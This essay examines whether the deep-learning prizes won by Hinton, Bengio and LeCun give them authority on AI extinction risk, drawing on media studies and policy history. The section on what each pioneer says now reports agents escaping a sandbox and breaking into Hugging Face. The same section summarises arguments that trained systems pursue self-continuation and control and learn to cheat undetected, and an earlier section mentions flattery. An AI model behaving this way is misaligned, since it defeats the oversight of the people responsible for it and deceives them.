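# Does Pioneering Credit in Deep Learning Confer Authority on AI Risk?

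## The three researchers and what they say about AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's artificial intelligence. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could end humanity. LeCun thinks the fear is groundless. Journalists who report these opinions usually mention the prize or the nickname "godfather of AI", which suggests that the people who built the technology are the people to ask about where it leads. Whether they are depends partly on what the three men built and on exactly what each of them says.

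### Neural networks, backpropagation and language models

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One unit can do very little, but a network with many layers (the "deep" in deep learning) can label a photograph "cat" from the brightness of its pixels if its weights have the right values.

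Training sets those values automatically. Engineers feed the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right answer (the loss, L), and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where w is the old weight, η is a small step size and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Backpropagation computes these rates efficiently. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the layers using the chain rule, so a single backward pass gives the rate for every weight, even in a network with billions of them. After a great many repetitions the network performs well. The engineers chose the design, the data and the loss, but the trained weights are a long list of numbers, and engineers cannot simply read off from them why the network gives a particular answer.

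A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network first trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. Bengio's blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which trial and error makes behaviour that scores well more likely. Developers use it to get a model to reason in steps before answering, carry out tasks with software tools, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. An agent is a model that takes actions on its own, for instance by running code or sending messages.

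### Their work and the prizes

Hinton is a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist, now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that persuaded many researchers that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, though who invented the method is disputed. He also developed the Boltzmann machine, a network that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* recounts that it built on earlier work by the physicist John Hopfield. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Google hired Hinton soon afterwards.

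LeCun, who is French, did research with Hinton in Toronto for a year before moving to Bell Labs in the United States. His best-known contribution is the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Banks used his networks to read handwritten cheques. He later became chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs.

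Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, worked with LeCun at Bell Labs early in his career. Around 2000 he and his colleagues built a language model that learned to represent each word as a list of numbers. In 2014, with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, he introduced attention, which lets a translation network give more weight to the words of the original that matter most for the next word of the translation. Today's large language models rely heavily on attention. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he is the most cited scientist alive. His recent work is mostly about safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* mentions, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a safer kind of advanced AI.

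The Association for Computing Machinery announced the 2018 Turing Award in March 2019, citing conceptual and engineering breakthroughs that had made deep neural networks a critical component of computing. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hinton and Hopfield that year's physics Nobel for basic discoveries and inventions that made it possible for neural networks to learn. The Nobel committee added in a social media post, which Popular Science quotes, that humanity now had "a new item in its toolbox". Both bodies rewarded methods that worked, not the winners' views about the future of AI. When the Turing Award was announced, Hinton and Bengio had not yet issued the warnings for which newspapers now quote them.

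### Extinction risk, loss of control and alignment

Extinction risk, one of three terms that recur in those warnings, is the probability that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. An estimate of it means little without a time period, since 10% within a decade is a much more serious claim than 10% within a century.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends that the people responsible for them did not intend, and those people can no longer stop or correct them. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) counts it as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk from AI, alongside destruction by weak actors who acquire powerful tools and the concentration of power among strong ones. Loss of control and extinction can occur together, but either can also occur without the other. A terrorist might kill enormous numbers of people with an AI that obeys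 every instruction, and an AI that nobody can switch off might do far less damage than killing everyone.

Alignment is the task of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Misalignment, the failure to achieve this, is already common in mild forms. Bengio's blog post gives the example of flattery. Human raters often score an agreeable answer above a true one, so training makes the model more agreeable and less truthful. Someone can accept that misalignment of this sort happens every day and still consider extinction very unlikely, because predicting extinction requires further claims about how capable AI will become, what it will then do and whether people will be able to stop it. The three men disagree about those claims.

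### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Before 2023, Hinton thought the danger was remote. That year he told The New York Times that he had believed machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. Popular Science reports that he had also thought text like ChatGPT's would not be possible in his lifetime. In May 2023 he left Google to speak about the dangers. CBS News covered his departure in *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google*.

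The pace of progress was one reason. Another, which Hinton explains in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, is that digital intelligence may have an advantage over human intelligence. Identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool their weights, so every copy gains what the others learned, while people have to pass on what they know in sentences.

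Bengio's turning point was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) recalled realising that things were moving much faster than he and his colleagues had anticipated, and that the systems he was trying would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. By 2024 he was losing sleep. He told The New York Times, in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, that he feared an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity.

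Both men gave these accounts after they had changed their minds, and they may remember the change as neater than it was. Still, both describe revising their estimate of when intelligent machines would arrive, rather than adopting a new theory of why such machines would be dangerous. They came to see the danger as a problem for their own generation instead of a later one.

LeCun saw the same progress but did not come to share their concern. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and AI has no such history. LeCun still holds that the danger is exaggerated. Fortune (2026) contrasts his statement that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk with his two co-winners' growing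 concern after ChatGPT.

### What each says now

In the autumn of 2026, all three men were commenting on the same events. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More incidents became known in September, and several researchers resigned from leading AI companies with public warnings.

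Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). On 9 September, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Hinton about a figure of that size. He replied that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate, though nobody really knows how to make a good one, and that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He added that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later revised that to 10 to 20, and now thinks it may be 10 or fewer.

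If nobody knows how to estimate the chance, it is not obvious how Hinton can rule out 1%. The most charitable reading is that he takes ignorance as a reason against any confident low figure. He said something close to this to *The Guardian* in October, when he spoke of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction over the coming decades. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports his explanation that he was not predicting anything and wanted only to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, since nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. The October range and the September answer are at least compatible, because the chance over several decades cannot be smaller than the chance over the first decade.

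Hinton's main reason concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims a system sets itself to reach the goal it was given. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, summarises an interview in which Hinton imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that nobody meant this, but it might still take control away from humans "because that's the way to get stuff done". Hinton acknowledges that AI has benefits, including new medical treatments. However, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* reports that by November he was saying humanity might have been better off without the technology.

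Bengio's blog post of 11 September makes a related argument more carefully, as a set of hypotheses. Reinforcement learning produces systems that behave as if they were pursuing whatever their training rewarded. For almost any goal, it helps to stay in operation, learn about the world and gain control over it; researchers call these instrumental goals. A larger model with longer training is better at finding actions that achieve its goals. If these steps are right, misbehaviour could become more severe as AI grows more capable. Bengio says that talk of what a system "seeks" is shorthand and implies nothing about consciousness. Later in the post, he warns that the companies' present remedies may hide the problem, because they may reward systems that cheat without being detected. 董 summarises this passage in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*.

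Bengio puts less weight than Hinton on a single number. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP in September that the destruction of humanity was "one extreme" among the possible outcomes and that the shutdown of a banking system would also be very serious. He does not think disaster is inevitable. Fortune described him as markedly more optimistic at the start of 2026, and in the September post he maintains that good governance and a different way of training AI can correct the problem. But he complains that the companies are not taking that path, and he told CBS News in November, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

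In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that *Fortune* published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline misapplies the words "zero concerns", which he used about the recent incidents with rogue agents, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. LeCun blames those incidents on poor human oversight and bad engineering. He said the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and called the whole affair "totally preventable".

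The three researchers disagree less about the facts of the Hugging Face break-in than their tone suggests. LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were told is close to Hinton's complaint that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it. They disagree about what to infer from the break-in. LeCun concludes that developers should build better sandboxes. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in *Time* that same September, Bengio (2026) described the incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control". He expects the next systems to be harder to contain than the last.

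### Credit, influence and epistemic authority

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected Hinton's figure in September 2026. According to 凤凰网, he said the number was not based on science or research, and was not scientific just because a scientist had said it. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, but his objection is useful because it helps separate three questions that are easily confused.

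One question is whether Hinton deserves credit for his part in deep learning. Historians and fellow researchers can answer that from papers, dates and experiments, and the answer doesn't depend on what he has said about extinction. Another is whether people listen to him. The evidence for that is in news coverage, opinion polls and what politicians do after they meet him. Influence here means the effect a person's words have on coverage, opinion or decisions, whether or not the words deserve it. Huang bothered to object, so he plainly thinks Hinton has a good deal of influence.

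The authority Huang denied is epistemic. A person has epistemic authority on a question when his holding a view gives others good reason to move their own beliefs towards it. This authority varies by question. Hinton has a great deal of it on how a Boltzmann machine learns, but that doesn't show whether he has any on the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. It also depends on whether his opinion tracks the truth. If he would have given the same warning whether the danger was large or small, his warning gives listeners no information about the danger, however many prizes he has won.

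Epistemic authority also differs from having a good argument. A reader who works through Bengio's steps about instrumental goals and finds them sound has a reason to worry that would be just as good if the steps came from an unknown student. Reputation matters when the reader cannot check the steps, or when the speaker gives a judgement without an argument, such as "10% is not unreasonable". Accepting that kind of judgement because of who made it is deference. Most people who hear about AI risk on the evening news have little to go on besides the speaker's reputation.

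## How scientific credit became media attention

Journalists and producers, rather than their audiences, generally choose who warns about AI on the news. They usually choose in a hurry, and pioneering credit helps explain whom they pick. Pioneering credit is public recognition for having originated a technique. It comes through prizes and citations. The three pioneers (Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, a label that doesn't settle who invented what) also receive it through their nickname, the "godfathers of AI".

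### The "godfather of AI"

Headline writers have used "Godfather of AI" for very different kinds of news. CBS News used it when Hinton left Google in 2023, and Popular Science when he won the Nobel Prize. In a 2026 headline, the "Godfather of AI" explained how humanity could end, while *Fortune* described "AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun" as having "zero concerns" about human extinction. Anyone who believed a speaker because of the label would have had to accept both of these conflicting views.

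The phrase "godfather of AI" is useful because it is short and most readers understand at once that the man was there at the beginning, whereas "joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award" means little to them. "Godfather" also hints that his word counts now, in addition to his role in the field's past.

Tom's Guide's 2026 article *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention* explicitly cites Hinton's scientific contributions, among them backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine, as the reason his warnings "carry significant weight and deserve careful attention". The news coverage shows that his warnings do carry weight, but the article doesn't connect Boltzmann machines with the chance of extinction.

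Nobody awards titles such as "godfather of AI", so any number of people can hold them. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, calls Hinton "one of the many 'godfathers'" of AI. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité*, a French-language report on Canadian newspapers, mention that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who built a learning machine in the late 1950s, is now called the father of deep learning. The figures journalists use to introduce the pioneers also vary. CBS News called Bengio the most cited scientist alive, while a commentary in The Logic, a Canadian business news site, ranked him 148th among the world's academics. Rankings can differ by database and counting method, and either one is enough to introduce a guest.

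Campaigners use the names too. The Logic's *Doom, Inc*, a special report on the movement that warns about AI, begins with Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, who received an email in late May with an "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". He had to read on to learn what he would be joining. The sender was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

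### Why journalists return to the same names

*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study of the academics who appear in news about AI, includes interviews with British technology journalists about their habits. A new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable, whereas someone who gave a quick, interesting quotation last month will probably do so again. One journalist said that broadcasters who find a person with "a plausible manner" tend to "stick to them for maybe too long". Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards subjects that had drawn readers before.

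Some of the journalists admitted to rewording quotations that other outlets or press offices had already published. One interview can therefore lead to several articles without anyone speaking to the researcher again.

A simple model illustrates how far this can go. Suppose that two equally good researchers have each been in the news once, and that every journalist who needs a quotation picks one of them at random, with odds proportional to their past appearances. Each has an even chance of getting the first call, and whoever gets it has a two-in-three chance of getting the next. In the long run, this process, which mathematicians call a Pólya urn, makes every division of the coverage equally likely, from even to wholly one-sided. In one case out of five, one researcher ends up with more than 90% of the coverage by luck alone.

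Journalists choose less mechanically than in the model, and the pioneers started ahead of everyone else. In the model, a famous prize works like a head start. If one researcher begins with nine media appearances and the other with one, the first can expect 90% of all later coverage, even if neither does anything else of note.

### Citations, industry ties and news mentions

The Reuters Institute's researchers also measured how unequal the coverage was. They searched Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who described themselves as specialists in AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks. They selected the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, then counted each person's mentions in connection with AI in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. They used a statistical model to test whether citations,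 academic field, length of career, gender or ties to industry were associated with more mentions.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned researchers: share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70% |
| Ten most mentioned researchers: share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Ten most cited researchers: share of news mentions | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Ten most cited researchers: share of citations | 27.4% | 20.2% |
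| Researchers with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |

Ten people in each country received most of the coverage, and most of them were not among the researchers other scientists cited most. The model showed no relation between citations and mentions, but ties to industry did predict mentions. The 16% of researchers with such ties received 64.8% of the mentions. In the model, an industry tie was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, although the Reuters Institute warns that these multiples are very uncertain. Technology companies' large press offices may explain part of the gap. These companies also like to hire academics who are already well known, so some researchers may have been famous before they took the job.

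Scientific credit may still affect media coverage. Everyone in the sample was already among the most cited AI researchers in the country, so it can't show whether being highly cited helps a researcher get covered in the first place. Citations are also only one form of credit, and a reporter who has never looked up a citation count will still have heard of the Nobel Prize. Hinton and Bengio worked in Canada and presumably fell outside both national samples.

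More plausibly, journalists respond to prominence, and scientific credit brings coverage when it makes a person prominent. Other things can also make a person prominent. Two of the twelve academics with more than 30 mentions were philosophers.

### Canadian newspapers before the warnings

A second study covers Canada, where Hinton and Bengio work. Dandurand and colleagues collected 7,244 articles about AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, *The Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. They used software to pick out the names of people and organisations, and interviewed 14 journalists.

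Bengio's name occurs nearly 500 times, in 344 articles, according to *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, a summary of research by Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023). Only a handful of politicians and technology executives, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The summary gives no count for Hinton but lists him among the few experts the newspapers relied on disproportionately. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the most-mentioned critic of AI, had 71 mentions.

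Hinton appeared more often in English-language newspapers and Bengio in French-language ones. They hold the same award for the same body of work, so the award cannot explain the difference. Hinton lives in Toronto, and Bengio is a French speaker in Montreal. Once both men were famous enough to be asked for comment, reporters seem to have called the one who was closer and spoke their readers' language.

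One journalist justified the preference by asking who could be better to talk about AI "than the one who is actually making it". That is a good reason to quote a researcher in an article about how a neural network learns. But the researchers in these articles seldom discussed technical matters, which journalists thought too complex for a general audience. Newspapers sought them out for their technical knowledge but mostly printed their opinions about what AI would do for society and the economy.

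In those years the opinions were largely favourable. Dandurand and colleagues complain that Bengio and Hinton used interviews to advocate developing and deploying AI, the technology they had spent their careers on. The more recent commentary in The Logic reports the opposite complaint from a critic named Janssen, who says that AI scaremongering has kept Canadians from learning about and adopting the technology, and that Bengio and Hinton are mainly responsible. Both complaints may be fair for their time. Together they make it hard to argue that the two men became prominent by frightening people, because they already had the newspapers' attention when they were encouraging investment.

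The change of message did not satisfy the earlier critics. When Bengio signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge objected that coverage of the letter overshadowed documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. Their underlying objection was to the narrow choice of speakers. They recommended that newsrooms talk to more social scientists, whom they had found almost absent from the coverage.

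### Extinction risk in the news before and after 2023

British newspapers were printing warnings about AI and human survival long before Hinton gave any. Nerlich searched a news database for articles that mentioned AI together with "existential risk", a term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. She found about 200 in the British press between 2007 and June 2023. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hawking and, from 2015, Musk dominated the coverage. None of the four had helped invent deep learning. Hinton enters her account only in 2023, as "a new player".

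Her survey is informal and depends on one search phrase, so it cannot measure how much any one person added to the coverage. It does show that newspapers would print the claim without an inventor behind it. Hinton's departure from Google came in the same few months as the pause letter, a public statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of executives and academics, and the first excitement over ChatGPT, so counting articles will not separate his effect from theirs.

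Hinton, unlike Hawking, could offer the story of a man who regretted his own work. Tom's Guide quotes him telling the BBC how sad it made him "that I put my life into developing this stuff". His regret made a better story than a cosmologist's opinion about AI, whether or not it was better evidence.

Leading American newspapers rarely discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence just before ChatGPT. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, and found that only a few mentioned such a threat. Most of the articles dealt with products already in use, and complaints that AI had fallen short of its promises were more common than grand predictions.

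The study also compares each article's tone with the people it cites. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that cited nobody with such a stake. Vicsek and colleagues count university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the product themselves. The sources did not necessarily set the tone, since a reporter who plans a critical article will look for critics.

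Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32 of the articles, and 56% of those articles gave more weight to AI's drawbacks. Hinton joined them when he left Google in May 2023. Journalists already used him as a source because he had helped make AI, and he was now making claims for which they had previously relied on activists and politicians.

People in the industry remained the usual sources after ChatGPT's release. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. She also found that reporters called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Her figures cover one newspaper for three months, but they fit older research. Nielsen, in *How news coverage,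 often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study of the British media in which 33% of sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities.

By 2024 LeCun was the only one of the three pioneers still working for a large technology company. If media visibility depended only on industry ties, he should have become far more visible than the other two. Neither Barakat nor Vicsek and colleagues counted the pioneers separately, so their studies don't show whether he did.

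### Does a famous name change what people believe?

Media coverage gives a speaker an audience, but the audience may still ignore him. Some of the clearest evidence that a famous name also affects judgement comes from economics. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper written by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, who worked at the same American university. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. Both men also helped to run the experiment. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

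Smith's name made people more willing to review the paper. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named him, compared with 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

Reviewers who accept an invitation because of a famous name may also be the most inclined to admire the work. To avoid this problem, the team compared 313 reviewers who had all accepted an anonymous invitation and saw a name, if any, only on the manuscript. Of those who saw Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw Smith's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, although both were the same for everyone. Huber and colleagues compare this with the halo effect, the tendency to let one good impression of a person influence other judgements about them.

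These reviewers were specialists with the whole paper in front of them. A television viewer who hears Hinton for twenty seconds has much less to judge him by besides his reputation, so the effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, since economists know who Vernon Smith is, while many viewers will be hearing Hinton's name for the first time, which may be why producers add the word "godfather".

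A more important difference from the case of AI risk is that Smith's name was on a paper in his own discipline, where his record is some evidence that his work is good. Hinton's prizes were for machine learning methods, and we can't infer from the reviewers' behaviour how people treat a laureate who makes predictions about something else. Reviewers may also have inferred more than fame or obscurity from the two economists' names, such as a difference in ethnic background. But Smith's name still cut the rejection rate by more than half compared with no name, a comparison that doesn't involve Inoua.

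There has been a public vote on AI itself, though a rough one. On 22 June 2023, Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a Toronto debate on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (Munk Debates, 2023), the organisers' announcement, introduced Bengio as a Turing Award winner and named LeCun as one of the men who shared the award with him. Tegmark spoke alongside Bengio, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell alongside LeCun.

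Before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience supported the resolution, which Bengio and Tegmark defended. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against it. LeCun and Mitchell won because victory goes to the side that gains support, though most of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

The three-point swing was small, and the second vote was unreliable. The voting system apparently failed on the night and the organisers collected votes by email, so the people who answered may not have been typical of those who attended. Munk Debates (2023) later shared an article from the Canadian outlet The Hub with the comment that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The result does not show this, because the swing would also have been three points if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other.

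Bengio and LeCun, on opposite sides, had both won the Turing Award, so it could add as much to one's case as to the other's. Listeners who wanted to choose between them had to use other grounds, such as their arguments, manner or debate partners.

Neither the vote nor the peer-review experiment isolates the effect of being an inventor. An experiment could do so by giving several randomly chosen groups the same warning about AI and changing only its stated source: an inventor of deep learning, an equally famous scientist from another field, an unknown safety researcher, or no source. If the inventor and the other famous scientist were equally persuasive, fame would be the likelier explanation. If the inventor persuaded more people, those people would be reasoning much as the Canadian journalist did. Repeating the test with a reassurance instead of a warning would show whether the "godfather"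 label helps LeCun as much as it helps Hinton.

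## How the pioneers' standing was used in policy

Since 2023, politicians in several countries have treated the three pioneers as people entitled to be heard on AI risk, which is what "standing" means here. Governments can question the pioneers, appoint them to panels and write their proposals into law, or they can hear the proposals and choose a different policy. Much of what the three men asked for is public, and so is what the politicians then did.

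### The extinction statement and the United Nations

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio are the first two signatories listed. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called them "Turing Award winners" and named them before the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. LeCun did not sign. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong forum post announcing the statement, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, LeCun's employer at the time.

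The sentence contains no argument, probability or date, so readers had little to judge it by except the names signed underneath. The organisers intended this because they wanted to show that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, and so make it easier for others to raise the subject.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded within two weeks. In his *opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he said that the alarm over generative AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" and that the world must take their warnings seriously. He named no signatory. He argued for listening to these people because they had built the technology, the same reason journalists gave for quoting the pioneers.

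Guterres also exaggerated the statement. He said the experts had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war, but they had only asked governments to give the two risks similar priority. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) criticise him for presenting the message as the uniform view of experts who are deeply divided. Fisher and Severini see some sound reasons for political leaders to defer to the AI community, since regulation needs the companies' cooperation and most people understand AI poorly. But they argue that forecasts about advanced AI depend heavily on beliefs about history and technological change, subjects in which computer scientists have no special training.

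Guterres announced plans for a high-level advisory body on AI at the same press conference, according to Ghana News Agency's *UN chief says AI danger alarm bells ‘are deafening’*, and launched it that October, five months after the signatories' statement. He had already said in his 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* that he intended to create an advisory body on AI, and the statement gave him a good occasion to do so. In his *remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he recalled telling the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would have a dramatic effect on work and society. Most of his June speech was about hate speech and disinformation, and he warned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing.

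### Hinton's meetings with governments

Hinton spent much of 2023 talking to politicians. Toronto Life's profile *Rage Against the Machine* describes a two-and-a-half-hour dinner with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, who had invited him to discuss what the country should do. The government later issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, "informed in part by that meeting". Signatories promised to manage risks, publish information about their systems and keep humans in charge of them. They included BlackBerry, Telus and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research centre that Hinton helped found.

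The government hoped to make such rules compulsory through Bill C-27. Hinton may have affected the wording of the code, but he did not start Canada's attempt to regulate AI, since the government had introduced the bill in June 2022, almost a year before he left Google. He also could not save the bill, which died in January 2025 when Trudeau suspended Parliament for reasons unrelated to AI.

Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, telephoned Hinton in early May 2023. Toronto Life mistakenly adds that the Commission has since put AI safeguards into the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. The safeguards are in the AI Act, a separate law that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. In 2023 negotiators were still arguing over how the act should treat large general-purpose models, so the call could have influenced that part,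 but no public evidence shows that it did.

In London, Hinton told a dozen of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's advisers to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because AI would destroy so many jobs. Britain did not introduce one, but Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023. Before the summit, Fortune (2023) treated it as a sign that governments "appear to have heard" the warnings of Hinton and others. The timing fits other explanations equally well. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, ChatGPT was in the news every day, and he wanted Britain to lead in AI.

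Hinton also spoke with the American senators Bernie Sanders and Jon Ossoff and with the office of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. In July the White House told him, before Congress knew, that several large companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. This was a courtesy to an important person, since the companies had already agreed. His reputation could also have got him a hearing with politicians who were less likely to agree with him, but he refused an invitation from a House committee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, telling Toronto Life that "The Republicans want fake news".

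### Testimony to the US Senate

Bengio testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers now thought human-level AI might be only years or decades away, and he called for regulation and much more safety research. In September the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced models. Congress did not enact the proposal.

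That same month LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued before the Senate Intelligence Committee for open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta had released one, Llama 2, in July.

LeCun favors open models partly because he expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. If a few companies own all the assistants, he argues, they will have great power over what the public reads and believes. He thinks open models would let people in every country build assistants that suit their own languages and values. He also argues that outsiders find faults faster when they can examine a model, as programmers do with open-source software, and that universities and small companies can't do useful research without access. He therefore concludes that governments should regulate products that use AI but not research and development.

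Bengio has replied that nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it, and that anyone who has the weights can train away the safeguards. Meta stood to gain from LeCun's position, but so did many academics with nothing to sell. LeCun worried mainly about a few companies having too much power, and Bengio about people misusing a capable model, though Bengio also considers concentrated power a catastrophic risk.

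American policy later moved toward LeCun's position on open models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting them for the time being because the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to keep monitoring them. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because they could spread American technology and values abroad. The administration could have made that geopolitical argument without LeCun.

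### LeCun and Bengio in the European debate

LeCun had a more formal role in France, where the government appointed him in September 2023 to a commission on AI policy. The commission also included Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, which released its first open model later that month. In March 2024 the commission recommended heavy public investment in AI and support for openness, and warned against excessive pessimism.

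In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the AI Act by proposing that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of detailed binding rules. LeCun had been making a similar argument in public, and his reputation made the position more respectable. But France had enough reason to hold it without him, because Mistral was lobbying for the same result and the government wanted a national champion. The final law was a compromise that puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts open models from some of them, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk.

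Bengio then chaired one of the groups of independent experts who drafted a code of practice explaining how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of those models. Meta, where LeCun still worked, refused to sign.

### The International AI Safety Report

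At Sunak's summit in November 2023, the participating governments agreed that Bengio should lead a report on what scientists know about advanced AI and its risks. The British announcement cited as credentials his Turing Award and his membership of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, to which Guterres had appointed him three months earlier. An interim version of the report followed in May 2024. The full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

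Ninety-six experts contributed to the 2025 edition, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. More than 100 worked on the 2026 edition. Writers summarised published research, then revised their drafts after comments from reviewers and the nominated experts. The experts controlled the final text and made no policy recommendations.

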